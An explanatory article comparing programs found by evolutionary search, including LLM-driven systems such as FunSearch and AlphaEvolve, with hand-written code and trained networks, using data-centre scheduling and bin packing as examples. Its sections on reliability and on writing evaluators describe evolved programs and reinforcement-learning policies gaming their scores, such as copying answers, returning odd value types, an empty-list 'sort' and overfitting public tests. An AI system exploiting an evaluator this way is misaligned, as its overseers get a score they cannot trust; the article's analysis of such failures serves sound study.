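# Programs produced by evolutionary search: their reliability and interpretability compared with hand-written code and trained neural networks

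## The three kinds of system and the claims made about them

An evolved program is code produced by an automatic search that repeatedly varies existing code, scores each variant and keeps the better ones. The classical method, genetic programming, varies programs by mutating them at random and exchanging parts between them. More recently, researchers have used large language models to write the variants. Google DeepMind released a prominent system that does this, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which describes work with AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems, divides the system into a population of programs, a generator (the language model) that introduces variation, and an evaluator, normally provided by the user, that scores each candidate.

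Besides evolving a program, someone who needs a system for a task can write a program by hand or train a neural network. In a hand-written program, a person designs the logic. A neural network is a large arithmetic expression with adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly calculating how its error would change with each weight, then adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

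Some engineers favour evolved code over neural networks because people can read and debug it. Sceptics have argued that code breaks too easily for evolution to work on it at all.

### One task and three finished objects

A data centre has to decide which machine runs each new job. *Learning to Score* (Asenov, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual two-step procedure. Filtering functions first remove the machines that cannot run the job, such as those with too little memory. Scoring functions then rank the rest, and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. A bad ranking strands resources, for example by leaving a machine with plenty of free memory but no free processor time to run more jobs.

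*Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes how Google's engineers wrote the scoring step of Borg, the company's scheduling system. Their original rule spread jobs across all machines, which left room for sudden load but broke the free space into pieces too small for large jobs. The opposite rule, "best fit", packs machines tightly and keeps others empty for large jobs, but it penalises any mistake in estimating what a job needs. The engineers settled on a hybrid that tries to reduce stranded resources, meaning those that can't be used because another resource on the same machine has run out. The hybrid packed their workloads about 3–5% more efficiently than best fit.

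The *Resource Bin Packing* page in the documentation for Kubernetes, a widely used open-source scheduler, gives a worked example of a hand-written rule for assigning jobs to machines. A job requests some memory, some processors and two units of a special device. Placing it on machine 1 would bring device use to 75%, memory use to 50% and processor use to 37.5%. The rule converts these to 7, 5 and 3 points, and their average, weighted by 5, 1 and 3, rounds to 5. Machine 2 gets 5, 7 and 10 points, and its weighted average rounds to 7, so under this rule the job goes to machine 2. An administrator who wants a different outcome can change a weight and recalculate the scores by hand.

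The evolved counterpart also comes from Borg. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, started their search from the scoring function that Google had in production and scored the variants in a simulator fed with past workloads. The winner is a few lines of Python. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take up, and m the share of its free memory. Then

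score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The part c + m is small when the machine has a lot of room. The part m/c + c/m equals 2 when the two shares are the same and grows as they diverge, so a lopsided fit scores badly. For a job that needs 2 processors and 4 GB of memory, a machine with 8 processors and 16 GB free scores −2.5. A machine with 4 processors and 32 GB free scores −4.875, and placing the job there would push it towards having spare memory but no free processors. Google deployed the function across its whole fleet, where Novikov and colleagues measured that it recovers 0.7% of computing resources on average.

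*A Kubernetes custom scheduler based on reinforcement learning for compute-intensive pods* (Zhou, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the trained network, which is very small. It takes six numbers about a machine (such as processor use, memory use and hours since it started), passes them through 32 intermediate units and produces one score. The network consists of 257 adjustable numbers, without names or comments. Training adjusted them until the score approximated a reward that Zhou and colleagues had written by hand, which, for example, gave 10 points for processor use between 40% and 70% and subtracted 2 points for each percentage point above 70%. In bulk deployments of compute-heavy jobs, the network lowered average processor use per machine by 10% compared with the default scheduler.

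### Form and search method

The three kinds of system differ in their form, which is either code or weights, and in the method that produced them, which is design, evolution or gradient descent. Many arguments fail to separate these two differences.

Novikov and colleagues say they chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning (training a network by trial and error on a reward) for the scheduler because its solution performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. Google DeepMind (2025) repeats the point and attributes these operational advantages to human-readable code. That seems right, and it means that evolutionary search contributed little to them, since the same four-term formula would be just as easy to read if an engineer had written it. The account of the scheduler gives no figures for the network, so readers cannot tell how large it was or how much worse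 it performed.

Some systems combine hand-written code with trained networks, and some networks are produced by evolution. Asenov and colleagues kept a job scheduler's eight hand-written scoring functions and trained a reinforcement-learning policy to choose how much weight each should get. In simulation, this improved performance by 33% on average over fixed weights. The policy is a network trained with gradients, but the scheduler that places the jobs is still code. Researchers have also long used evolution to set the weights of networks directly, which is called neuroevolution. AlphaEvolve can also edit the code that defines a network. In an illustration by Novikov and colleagues, a language model adds layers to an image classifier and changes its training procedure, and the evaluator returns the resulting classifier's accuracy. In their best-known mathematical result, evolution rewrote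 a program that runs gradient descent, and that program found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous record.

| System | Form of the finished object | Method that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Borg's hybrid score (Verma and colleagues) | Code | Design |
| Borg's later score (Novikov and colleagues) | Code | Evolution, starting from production code |
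| Tuned scoring functions (Asenov and colleagues) | Code | Design for the functions, a gradient-trained policy for their weights |
| Small scheduling network (Zhou and colleagues) | Weights | Gradient descent |
| Image classifier in the AlphaEvolve illustration (Novikov and colleagues) | Weights | Evolution for the design, gradient descent for the weights |

A fair test changes one factor at a time. Comparing evolved code with hand-written code gives evidence about the effect of evolution, while comparing code with a neural network of equal ability gives evidence about the effect of form. Comparing an evolved seven-line function with a large trained network changes form, method and size at once.

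### Three claimed differences

The claim about differentiability concerns what happens after a small change. Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, points out that flipping a comparison in a program, or replacing an addition with a subtraction, can change its behaviour everywhere and discontinuously. A network's output changes smoothly, or at least piecewise smoothly, with its weights, and this is what lets gradient descent proceed by small steps. (Furman's larger thesis, that training a network amounts to a search for programs, is a separate matter.)

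The scheduling task supports this, with two complications. Deleting the minus sign in the evolved formula sends every job to the worst available machine, while slightly changing one of the network's 257 weights barely changes its scores. First, small changes to the evolved formula's constants also have little effect, so giving one of its terms a coefficient of 1.01 barely changes the scores. The large changes in behaviour come from altering the code's structure, and a network also has a structure, which gradient descent normally leaves unchanged. Second, both systems choose the machine with the highest score, so a tiny change in the scores can still send a job to a different machine when two are nearly tied.

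The claim about redundancy comes from an older exchange on the forum LessWrong, under *Automatic programming, an example*. The post presents a program evolved by genetic programming to predict a planet's orbital period from its nearest and farthest distances to the Sun. One commenter objected that "Program code does not have the redundancy or flexibility of genetics". In DNA, several triplets of letters specify the same amino acid, so many mutations have no effect, and the commenter considered this redundancy a precondition for evolution. Another commenter replied that a well-written program may lack redundancy but that many real programs have it, for instance in unused variables and functions. A further reply argued that redundancy matters in biological evolution but that evolution in general need not depend on it.

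Networks have similar redundancy. Furman gives the example of dead neurons, which never become active for any input, so the network behaves like a smaller one without them. Reordering a network's intermediate units, along with their connections, also leaves its output unchanged. For the scheduling network's 32 units, reordering alone gives about 2.6 × 10^35 arrangements of the weights with identical behaviour. Code also has redundancy, since a programmer can write m/c + c/m as (m² + c²)/(mc) or reorder the terms. It is harder to establish how much redundancy code has and whether a search can use it.

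The same sceptic claimed that code has rigid semantics and "shatters if a single character is wrong". Each instruction has one exact meaning, so on this view any error would break the program completely, whereas damage to a neural network would only make it somewhat worse. Someone in the thread replied that a syntax error is like a fatal mutation, which is easy to detect and discard, and suggested mutating the parse tree, the structured form of a program, instead of its text. The evolutionary system in the post already rejected any variant with a syntax error and went back to the last working version.

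That answer covers code that will not run, but not code that runs and is wrong. The scheduling formula provides a counterexample for the second case. If the term c/m is deleted, the program still runs and still penalises a machine where the job would take a large share of memory and a small share of processors. But it no longer penalises the reverse case, so in the example above it now picks the machine with 4 processors and 32 GB. The error is only partial, even though the program is written in an exact language. One example shows only that such errors exist, and the sceptic could still be right about most errors.

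### What "reliable" and "interpretable" mean here

Reliability covers four things that a tester can check separately: correct results on specified cases, correct results on new cases, tolerance of damage, and freedom from tricks that fool the evaluator. The specified cases are those used in the search, the training or the programmer's own tests, and correct results on them are the most basic requirement. The LessWrong sceptic said that passing tests never shows a program to be free of errors. The reply was that good tests raise the odds that a program is right, and that people routinely ship useful software with bugs. Both points are true of evolved programs, hand-written programs and trained networks.

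Held-out cases, which played no part in producing the system, give stronger evidence. The post reports that the orbit program had errors of at most 1.08% on the nine bodies that guided its evolution and between 1.05% and 3.19% on a comet and six asteroids, but a commenter who compiled the code could not reproduce the percentages. Novikov and colleagues also checked the Borg function on recent workloads that the search had not used. The hardest held-out cases are out-of-distribution, meaning they differ systematically from the cases used in the search or training. Asenov and colleagues trained their policy on clusters of 30 to 180 machines and tested it on clusters of 200 to 400, with types of cluster and workload that were absent from training.

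To measure tolerance of damage, a tester changes the system and keeps the test cases the same. A random change to a program is a neutral mutation if the program still passes its tests. The fraction of random changes that are neutral is the program's mutational robustness, which researchers have measured for real software. The analogous test for a neural network adds noise to its weights or removes units.

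Finally, the system should be free of evaluator exploits, meaning that its score should not come from a gap in the evaluator. In the orbit post, the evolving code was not allowed to write to the variables that held the true answer and the penalty. Otherwise, the post explains, evolution would soon have copied the answer into the guess or set the penalty to minus one million.

Newer systems have the same problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, mentions candidates that get an undeserved high score by returning an unexpected type of value. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) reports a subtler case from algebraic geometry. The search was for a function that ranks singularities, roughly the points where a shape isn't smooth, by their numerical features. In early runs, the evolved functions scored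 well by relying on a quantity that tracked how many steps the procedure had already taken, which gave no information about the singularity. Trained networks are prone to this too. Asenov and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often finds unintended shortcuts to high reward.

These tests don't cover one kind of safety. The Borg function only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job, so even a very bad score cannot result in a job being placed on a machine without room for it. Novikov and colleagues call the resulting decisions correct by construction. The guarantee comes from the surrounding scheduler and would hold equally well if a trained network ranked the machines instead.

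Interpretability needs more care, because people use the word for different things. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which extracts useful information about a model without necessarily showing how it works. Transparency has three levels in this scheme:

- Simulatability: a person can take in the whole model at once, or work through every calculation from input to output in reasonable time.
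- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the learning procedure itself, for example well enough to prove that it will converge on a unique solution.

The scheduling systems compare differently at each level. Anyone with a calculator can simulate the evolved formula in a minute. The 257-number network takes 224 multiplications per machine, which is tedious but possible, so by the strict definition it is nearly as simulatable. It does much worse on decomposability. Its six inputs have plain meanings, but nobody assigned meanings to its 32 intermediate units, whereas each weight in the Kubernetes rule sets how much a resource counts. Evolved code has no obvious advantage in algorithmic transparency, since an evolutionary search that relies on a language model has no stronger guarantee than gradient descent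 on a deep network.

Lipton also warns against treating any kind of model as interpretable in itself. A long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The warning applies to evolved programs too, because AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines of code, and the short Borg function may not be typical of its output.

Post-hoc explanations can be plausible but wrong. Code that a language model has evolved often includes comments explaining what each part is for. These comments deserve the same caution, because the evaluator normally scores what the code does without checking whether the comments are true.

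### From claims to experiments

These definitions make each claimed difference measurable. To test the effect of differentiability, an experimenter can give a gradient method and an evolutionary method the same task and scoring function, with the same form of solution where possible, and compare the results on held-out cases. If solutions that score equally in the search also do equally well on new cases, the gradient mainly affects how much computation the search takes. To test the effect on interpretability, the experimenter can give readers both solutions and ask them to predict how each behaves.

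To measure redundancy, the experimenter makes random changes to working programs and trained networks and counts how many still pass their tests. The experimenter has to decide what size of change to a weight is equivalent to deleting one statement, and the result may depend heavily on that choice. A high count shows only that the systems tolerate damage. To find out whether this tolerance also helps with generalisation, the experimenter has to test whether the more tolerant systems do better on held-out cases.

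To test the claim that programs have rigid semantics, one can introduce errors one at a time, each leaving the code able to run, and record how far the score falls after each. If the sceptic is right, most errors will cause either no loss or a total loss. Damaging a network one weight or one unit at a time should then cause losses spread out between those extremes.

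## Running the search: random mutation and language models as authors of variants

Genetic programming and language-model-driven evolution both repeatedly vary, score and select programs, and differ mainly in how they produce the variants. Genetic programming changes code at random, without using information about what the code does. A language model bases its changes on the prompt and on patterns in the human-written code it learned from.

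### Genetic programming step by step

Genetic programming usually stores a program as a tree. The leaves, called terminals, are inputs and constants. The branching points, called functions, are operations such as addition. In the tree for x·x + 1, the root is an addition, its left branch multiplies x by x, and its right branch is the constant 1. The computer works out the lowest branches first and passes their values up to the root.

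The search begins with a population of random trees. To grow one, the computer picks a function for the root and fills each slot below it with another function or a terminal. At a set depth it allows only terminals, so every branch ends. It then runs each program on the test cases and adds up the errors. This total is the program's fitness, and lower is better. Nearly all random programs are useless, but some have smaller errors than others, so selection can favor those.

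In tournament selection, the computer draws a few programs at random and makes the one with the lowest error a parent. Only their ranking matters, not how far apart their errors are, so one outstanding program can't fill the next generation with its offspring. A mediocre program still sometimes becomes a parent because the others drawn with it were worse.

But adding up the errors hides useful information. Suppose a specialist program is right on one test case and off by 5 on two others, for a total of 10, while a generalist is off by 3 on all three, for a total of 9. The generalist always wins a tournament between them, although the specialist has solved part of the problem. Lexicase selection keeps the cases separate. It shuffles the test cases, keeps only the programs with the lowest error on the first case, then keeps the best of those on the next case, and continues until one program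 remains or the cases run out. The specialist becomes a parent whenever its case comes up first, which happens one time in three.

Parents produce offspring in two main ways. Mutation cuts off a random branch and grows a new random one in its place. Crossover copies a random branch of one parent into a random place in another. *Example of a Run of Genetic Programming* (2003), a tutorial page from John Koza's company Genetic Programming Inc., gives the typical makeup of a new generation as about 90% crossover offspring, 8% unchanged copies and 1% mutants.

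Cutting and pasting at random would normally produce nonsense, such as the sum of a number and a piece of text. Koza, whose 1992 book *Genetic Programming* set out the method, therefore required every function to accept whatever any other function or terminal can produce, a property called closure. Ordinary division breaks this rule because it fails at zero, so genetic programming uses a "protected" division that returns 1 when the divisor is zero. Riccardo Poli, a computer scientist at the University of Essex, explains in a tutorial that if the starting programs are valid and the operators preserve validity, no program in the run can contain a syntax error, and that closure also rules out run-time errors.

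A search over trees therefore never produces the single wrong character that the LessWrong sceptic had in mind. Closure guarantees that every program runs, but not that its answers are sensible. Returning 1 for a division by zero, for example, is an arbitrary choice that evolved code can come to depend on.

### One crossover worked through

In this example, the target is x² + x + 1, tested at x = −1, 0 and 1, where the correct answers are 1, 1 and 3. Two programs in the population, x·x + 1 and x + 1, each have a total absolute error of 2. Crossover replaces the constant in x·x + 1 with the whole of x + 1, which gives x·x + (x + 1).

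| x | Target | x·x + 1 | Error | x + 1 | Error | x·x + (x + 1) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | | 2 | | 2 | | 0 |

The crossover combined a squared term from one parent with a linear term from the other, and neither parent could have reached the target by adjusting its constant. A crossover that reached the target was also fairly likely. Any of the five branches in the tree for x·x + 1 can be replaced with any of the three in the tree for x + 1, which gives 15 possible transplants in this direction. Three hit the target exactly, because x + 1 can replace the constant or either x. Of the rest, one reduces the error to 1, eight leave it at 2 and three make it worse.

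*Example of a Run of Genetic Programming* uses the same target but measures error as the area between the two curves from −1 to 1. The error is 0.67 for x + 1 and 1.0 for x² + 1, although the two programs scored equally on the three test points. The choice of test cases affects which programs become parents, even when the target stays the same. In the same run, mutation replaces the constant 2 with x divided by x, which equals 1 under protected division, even at x = 0. This reduces the program's error from 1.67 to 1.00.

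### Why random edits stalled on longer programs

The example works because the trees are tiny. If a program has 20 instructions and each could be replaced by any of 30 others, there are 600 ways to change one instruction and 171,000 ways to change two. With 200 instructions, the numbers rise to 6,000 and about 18 million. If an improvement needs two changes that are useless separately, selection does not favor a program that has only one of them. The search must then make both changes at once, or keep one by luck until the other occurs. These counts overstate the difficulty if several different changes would work, but the number of useless edits still grows quickly with program length.

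Researchers measured how well random variation worked on two shared sets of programming exercises. Helmuth and Spector published the first, the General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite (now known as PSB1), in 2015. It has 29 problems, mostly from introductory textbooks, and *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (2023) rates them as beginner level. *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021) defends the suite as realistic because good software consists of short functions. That is a fair defence of the individual exercises, but a working system also needs many such functions to fit together, which PSB1 does not test.

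By 2021, researchers had reported at least one success on most of the problems. *Choose Your Programming Copilot* (2021) counted up to 25 solved problems for the two most successful families of genetic programming and seven for a third. GitHub Copilot, an early programming assistant built on a language model, solved 24. No genetic programming system had solved Wallis Pi, which asks for an approximation of π using a long product, or Word Stats, which asks for statistics about the words in a text.

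These counts make the method look better than it is, because a problem counts as solved after one success in one paper. *Lexicase Selection of Specialists* (2019) reports that, with lexicase selection, more than 75 runs in 100 succeeded on some problems and around 25 in 100 on others. It also mentions that an easy step, automatically deleting code that isn't needed to pass the training cases, makes the programs more likely to pass unseen ones.

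The second suite, PSB2, has 25 harder tasks from coding sites and university courses. In *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025) ran PushGP 100 times on each task. PushGP is a genetic programming system that represents a program as a sequence of instructions instead of a tree. Each run had 200 examples to learn from and counted as a success only if its program passed all of them and 2,000 further test cases. Hernandez and colleagues chose the settings that had worked best in earlier studies, mutating programs by random insertion and deletion, without crossover. They also used a variant of lexicase based on only a quarter of the examples in each generation. Earlier work had found that this variant solved 17 of the tasks, compared with 13 for standard lexicase.

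PushGP again solved 17 tasks at least once, but only 442 of its 2,500 runs (18%) succeeded. For comparison, Hernandez and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to write a Python function for each task in a single attempt, which they also repeated 100 times per task.

| Successful attempts out of 100 | Number of tasks, PushGP | Number of tasks, GPT-4o with description and examples |
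|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 7 |
| 1 to 9 | 7 | 1 |
| 10 to 50 | 5 | 3 |
| More than 50 | 5 | 14 |

PushGP and GPT-4o solved similar numbers of tasks but differed greatly in how often they succeeded. PushGP converted text to camel case (a naming style without spaces) once in 100 runs, while GPT-4o did so every time. GPT-4o wrote one program per run, whereas a PushGP run could try up to 1.2 million (1,000 in each of 1,200 generations).

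This comparison favoured GPT-4o in two ways. GPT-4o received a description of each task in words, which PushGP cannot use, and most of the tasks came from public websites, so its training data may have contained solutions. Given only the examples, GPT-4o solved 15 tasks. PushGP solved five tasks that GPT-4o never solved with any prompt, though it solved four of them in only one to three runs out of 100 each. Much stronger language models have appeared since, so the figures for GPT-4o are out of date.

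### FunSearch: a language model in place of random edits

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) use a language model to write the variants in an evolutionary search. They argue that genetic programming requires someone to choose the allowed mutations for each problem, and that choosing well requires knowing something about what the solution might look like. A language model has learned common patterns and routines from human code, so its suggestions are more often useful than random mutations. They describe the model only as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs with occasional interesting ideas.

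Their system, FunSearch, evolves one function inside a fixed program, called the skeleton. One of its targets was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line (counting lines that wrap around the edges). The skeleton starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. The evolved function assigns the priorities, and its initial version gives every point the same value.

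To build a prompt, FunSearch draws two earlier versions of the function from its database. It labels the lower-scoring one version 0 and the higher-scoring one version 1, then adds a header for version 2 with an empty body. The language model writes the body, continuing a sequence in which the later version scores higher. The evaluator runs the result and discards it if it takes too long, uses too much memory or returns something invalid. Otherwise the new function enters the database with its score.

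The database has to preserve variety, because a search that keeps only the current best program soon produces nothing but small variations on it. To do this, FunSearch divides the programs into separate populations, called islands, which evolve independently. Every four hours it also empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each emptied island with the best program from a surviving island.

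Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that have the same score on every individual input, an idea related to lexicase. It then draws a group at random, with a probability that rises with the group's score s:

P(i) = exp(s_i/T) / Σ_j exp(s_j/T)

The temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. At T = 1, a group with a score of 10 is about 2.7 times as likely to supply the next program as a group with a score of 9, and at T = 0.5 it is about 7.4 times as likely. FunSearch lowers T as the island fills up and resets it periodically, so the search alternates between exploring broadly and concentrating on the highest-scoring groups. Within a group, it is more likely to pick shorter programs, which works against bloat, the growth of evolved code without a matching gain in score.

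The search still takes many attempts. FunSearch's results required about a million samples from the language model, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a better one. In eight dimensions they found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any previously known, but only four of their 140 runs found one that large. On easier targets, such as rules for packing items into bins, every run beat the baseline.

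### AlphaEvolve: whole files and fewer attempts

AlphaEvolve extends this method from one function of 10–20 lines to entire files of up to several hundred lines, in any programming language. The user puts special comments around the regions that the system may rewrite, and the rest of the code stays fixed. The regions must already contain working code, which can be as trivial as a function that returns a constant.

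Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve prompts that contain several earlier programs with their scores, the program to improve, and instructions on how to propose changes. Users can add equations, explanations or whole research papers, and a separate evolutionary process can improve the instructions. The language model usually replies with a list of edits, each giving an exact passage from the current program and its replacement. For very short programs, it can rewrite the whole code instead. Novikov and colleagues used two models, a fast one to try many ideas and a stronger one for occasional better suggestions.

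Evaluation can proceed in stages. A new program is first run on a small or easy set of tests, and only programs that do well enough go on to harder tests that take more computation. This saves a lot of computation when a full evaluation is slow, and AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computing time on a single candidate. Users can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as simplicity, and add the grade to the score.

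The archive combines islands with an approach inspired by MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts programs into a grid by features such as length or complexity. Each cell holds the best program found so far with those features. A long program with a middling score can therefore stay in the archive if it is the best of the long ones, and it may later contribute an idea that the highest-scoring program lacks.

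Novikov and colleagues tested the parts of AlphaEvolve by removing them one at a time. Without evolution, the language model received the same starting program every time, and results were clearly worse on both test problems. Results were also worse when they removed background information from the prompts. On the matrix multiplication problem, using only a small language model worsened results too, whereas FunSearch had gained little from larger models. With better models and fuller prompts, AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. In May 2026, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve team reported that the system took two days to find better rules for what a computer should discard from its fast memory, work that had previously taken people months.

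### AgenticEvolve: experiments between evaluations

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the language model writes each variant without being able to run it. Its only information about how a program behaves comes from the results of earlier evaluations. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, October 2026) gives each island its own language-model agent, which keeps a continuous record of its work. Before submitting a program, the agent can write and run up to ten scripts of its own, for example to generate test data, measure where the current program fails or fit a constant. It can also read programs from other islands, and it chooses which program to build on.

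Peng and colleagues measured what the experiments add by running an otherwise identical version without them. They also ran OpenEvolve, an open-source implementation of AlphaEvolve. One task was bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and the program chooses a bin for each. The agents had access to the evaluator's method of generating items but not to the test sequences. Peng and colleagues ran each method five times with each of three inexpensive language models.

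The starting rule was best fit, which puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. It used 6.6% more bins than a theoretical minimum. With DeepSeek's model, AgenticEvolve cut the excess to 3.4% on average, compared with 5.5% when it ran without experiments and 5.7% for OpenEvolve. The results with the other two models were similar, and AgenticEvolve also had the best averages on a second task, scheduling jobs in a factory. In five of the six combinations of task and model, it matched within 20 evaluations the final result that OpenEvolve reached using up to 180.

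One run shows how the experiments helped. The agent generated 400 sequences of items and examined the space left over at the end. It found that 58% of the waste was in gaps of less than 20 units, which no item could fill because the smallest item had size 20. It then estimated U(L), the space that would end up wasted in a bin with L units free. When L is below 20, all of the space is wasted, so U(L) equals L. For larger L, U(L) is mostly between 7 and 11. When placing an item of size s, the agent's rule scores each bin by U(L) − U(L − s), the waste avoided by putting the item there.

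Suppose an item of size 50 could go into a bin with 65 units free or one with 110. Best fit picks the first and leaves an unusable gap of 15. If 9 is a typical value of U for roomy bins, the agent's rule scores the first bin 9 − 15 = −6 and the second 9 − 9 = 0, so it picks the second. The agent adjusted the values of U on its own sequences before submitting anything, and its first submission reduced the excess on the hidden tests from 6.6% to 5.4%.

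Experiments also helped with equations. On 12 problems that required recovering a scientific formula from data, AgenticEvolve found the right structure in 11, compared with six for the version without experiments and one for PySR, a modern genetic programming system. Each method ran only once per problem, so small differences would mean little, but the gap between 11 and one is unlikely to be due to chance.

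On bin packing and factory scheduling, AgenticEvolve cost several times as much per run with the experiments as without them, though its average cost per run never exceeded $4.50. On the equations, it cost less with the experiments, at $6.54 in total against $12.12 without them. Both versions had the same number of evaluations on bin packing and scheduling, and Peng and colleagues did not test whether the cheaper version would catch up if the money saved went toward more evaluations. They also did not test stronger language models, which might need the experiments less.

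| System | How it produces a variant | What it works from | Programs scored in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushGP (Hernandez and colleagues) | Random insertions and deletions | A parent program | Up to 1.2 million |
| FunSearch (Romera-Paredes and colleagues) | A language model completes a function | Two earlier versions | About a million |
| AlphaEvolve (Novikov and colleagues) | Language models edit a file | Earlier programs, scores and background information | Thousands |
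| AgenticEvolve (Peng and colleagues) | An agent edits and tests a program | The island's history and the agent's own experiments | 90 in the bin-packing and scheduling tasks |

The tasks differ, so the last column can't be used to rank the systems. It does show that the work has shifted from scoring variants to writing them. PushGP uses almost no computation to write a variant, and nearly all the information in its search comes from scoring. AgenticEvolve uses most of its computation to decide what to submit.

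### What evolution changes during a run

A better score at the end of a run might mean that the search found a new algorithm, found better constants for the old one, or adapted the program to the particular test cases. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined complete records of 121 runs to tell these possibilities apart. The runs contained 10,672 different programs and came from four systems: OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve. Five language models wrote the variants. Six of the tasks were mathematical constructions in Python, such as packing circles, and ten were C++ problems from AtCoder contests, which rank programs by score instead of marking them pass or fail. Each run lasted 100 rounds.

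A median of six edits separated the starting program from the final best one on the mathematical tasks, and only four on the contest problems. Most of the other rounds went into branches that did not lead to the best program.

Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model sort every edit into nine overlapping types. One of the researchers labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's answers, and the two sets of labels agreed well overall. Changes to numerical constants were by far the most common type. But edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm were more likely to improve the score, with odds 1.55 times those of other edits. The odds ratio was 1.61 for edits that made the same computation more efficient, and 3.58 for edits that added or removed an outside software library. The last figure is the least certain, because it rests on 104 edits and this was the one type on which the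 model and the human labeller did not agree well. Changes to constants were still over-represented among the edits that set a new best score.

The language model also often restored deleted code. In the median run, about 30% of the lines it added were ones that an earlier edit in the same line of descent had deleted. In one run, an edit changed a cooling rate (a constant that controls how quickly a search settles down) from 0.99992 to 0.99988. A few rounds later, the search restored the old value, then deleted and restored it again. The share of restored lines grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

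Pelleriti and colleagues describe the restored lines as exact copies, but according to their appendix, the 30% also includes lines that match except for their numbers and lines with only comments or spaces. The share of exact copies is therefore probably lower. Restoring a line can help by undoing a bad edit, but the same constant coming back repeatedly suggests that the language model had no effective record of what the search had already tried.

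The most revealing test separated structure from constants. Write a program as p = s(θ), where s is its structure and θ the list of its adjustable constants. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs, held s fixed and tuned θ with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that builds a statistical model of how the score depends on the constants and uses it to choose which values to try next. The gap

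Δ = (best score of the whole evolutionary run) − (best score from tuning θ alone)

then measures what the rest of the run added beyond tuning. Each program had a median of six constants, and the tuning used only 24 evaluations.

Tuning improved 22 of 36 programs. Pelleriti and colleagues compared the tuned score with the run's final best score for 15 of them, and tuning matched or beat the final best score in 13. In the most extreme case, the task was to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Evolution reached a score of 0.521 in 100 rounds, and tuning a program from the middle of the same run reached 0.886.

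This is strong evidence that the later part of these runs mostly adjusted numbers, and did so inefficiently. Earlier rounds may still have discovered structure, which the programs from the middle of a run would already contain. To measure that contribution, someone would have to tune the starting programs in the same way and compare the results. The 15 cases also come from mathematical tasks, where scores often depend on finely adjusted constants, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of program.

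In another experiment, Pelleriti and colleagues tested whether improvements depended on one lucky program. For each of 36 moments when a run had set a new best score, they gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program, but the new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. Much of an improvement therefore seems to come from the material the search had put into the prompt, which several different programs can use.

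While evolving programs for the contest problems, the systems scored them on public tests. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the programs on AtCoder's private tests, in 30 combinations of system and problem. They report that two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that the public score rose while the private score fell. However, their breakdown by system shows three that did so: EvoX on three of eight problems, OpenEvolve on three of nine and ShinkaEvolve on two of six.

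Most of the losses were small, some only one or three rating points, but three were severe. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the private tests while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610, although both had improved on the public ones. Nine of the 30 combinations overfitted, nine improved on both sets of tests, and the remaining 12 showed no change on the private tests. A rising score during the search was therefore an unreliable sign that the program had really improved.

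Evolution can still find new structure. In FunSearch's work on a problem related to cap sets, the best function treated certain groups of coordinates alike, a symmetry that tuning constants would not have produced. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed this symmetry in the code, restricted the search to symmetric solutions and improved a mathematical bound further than the original search had. AgenticEvolve's bin-packing rule is also a different algorithm from best fit, though its main idea, avoiding gaps too small to fill, already appears in FunSearch's published rules. The idea may have come from the language model's training data.

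New structure seems to come from a small number of edits, often early in a run, and the final score alone does not show how much an evolved program contains. Someone deciding whether the program is worth using can check, with little computation, how much the new structure matters by tuning the original program's constants with an ordinary optimiser. If tuning closes most of the gap between the two programs' scores, the simpler original with better constants will usually be the better choice, since people already understand how it works.

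## Writing the evaluator, and how evolved programs exploit it

Selection keeps the programs that score well, whether or not they do what the user wanted. When a language model writes the variants, its prompt usually describes the task, so most variants are real attempts at it, but the description doesn't affect which ones survive. If one variant in thousands scores highly by exploiting a gap in the evaluator, the search keeps it and builds on it.

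GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code, scoring each candidate by the number of tests it passes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, reports that MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program with tests that checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. The evolved repair returned an empty list, which passed because it has no numbers out of order. The tests should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

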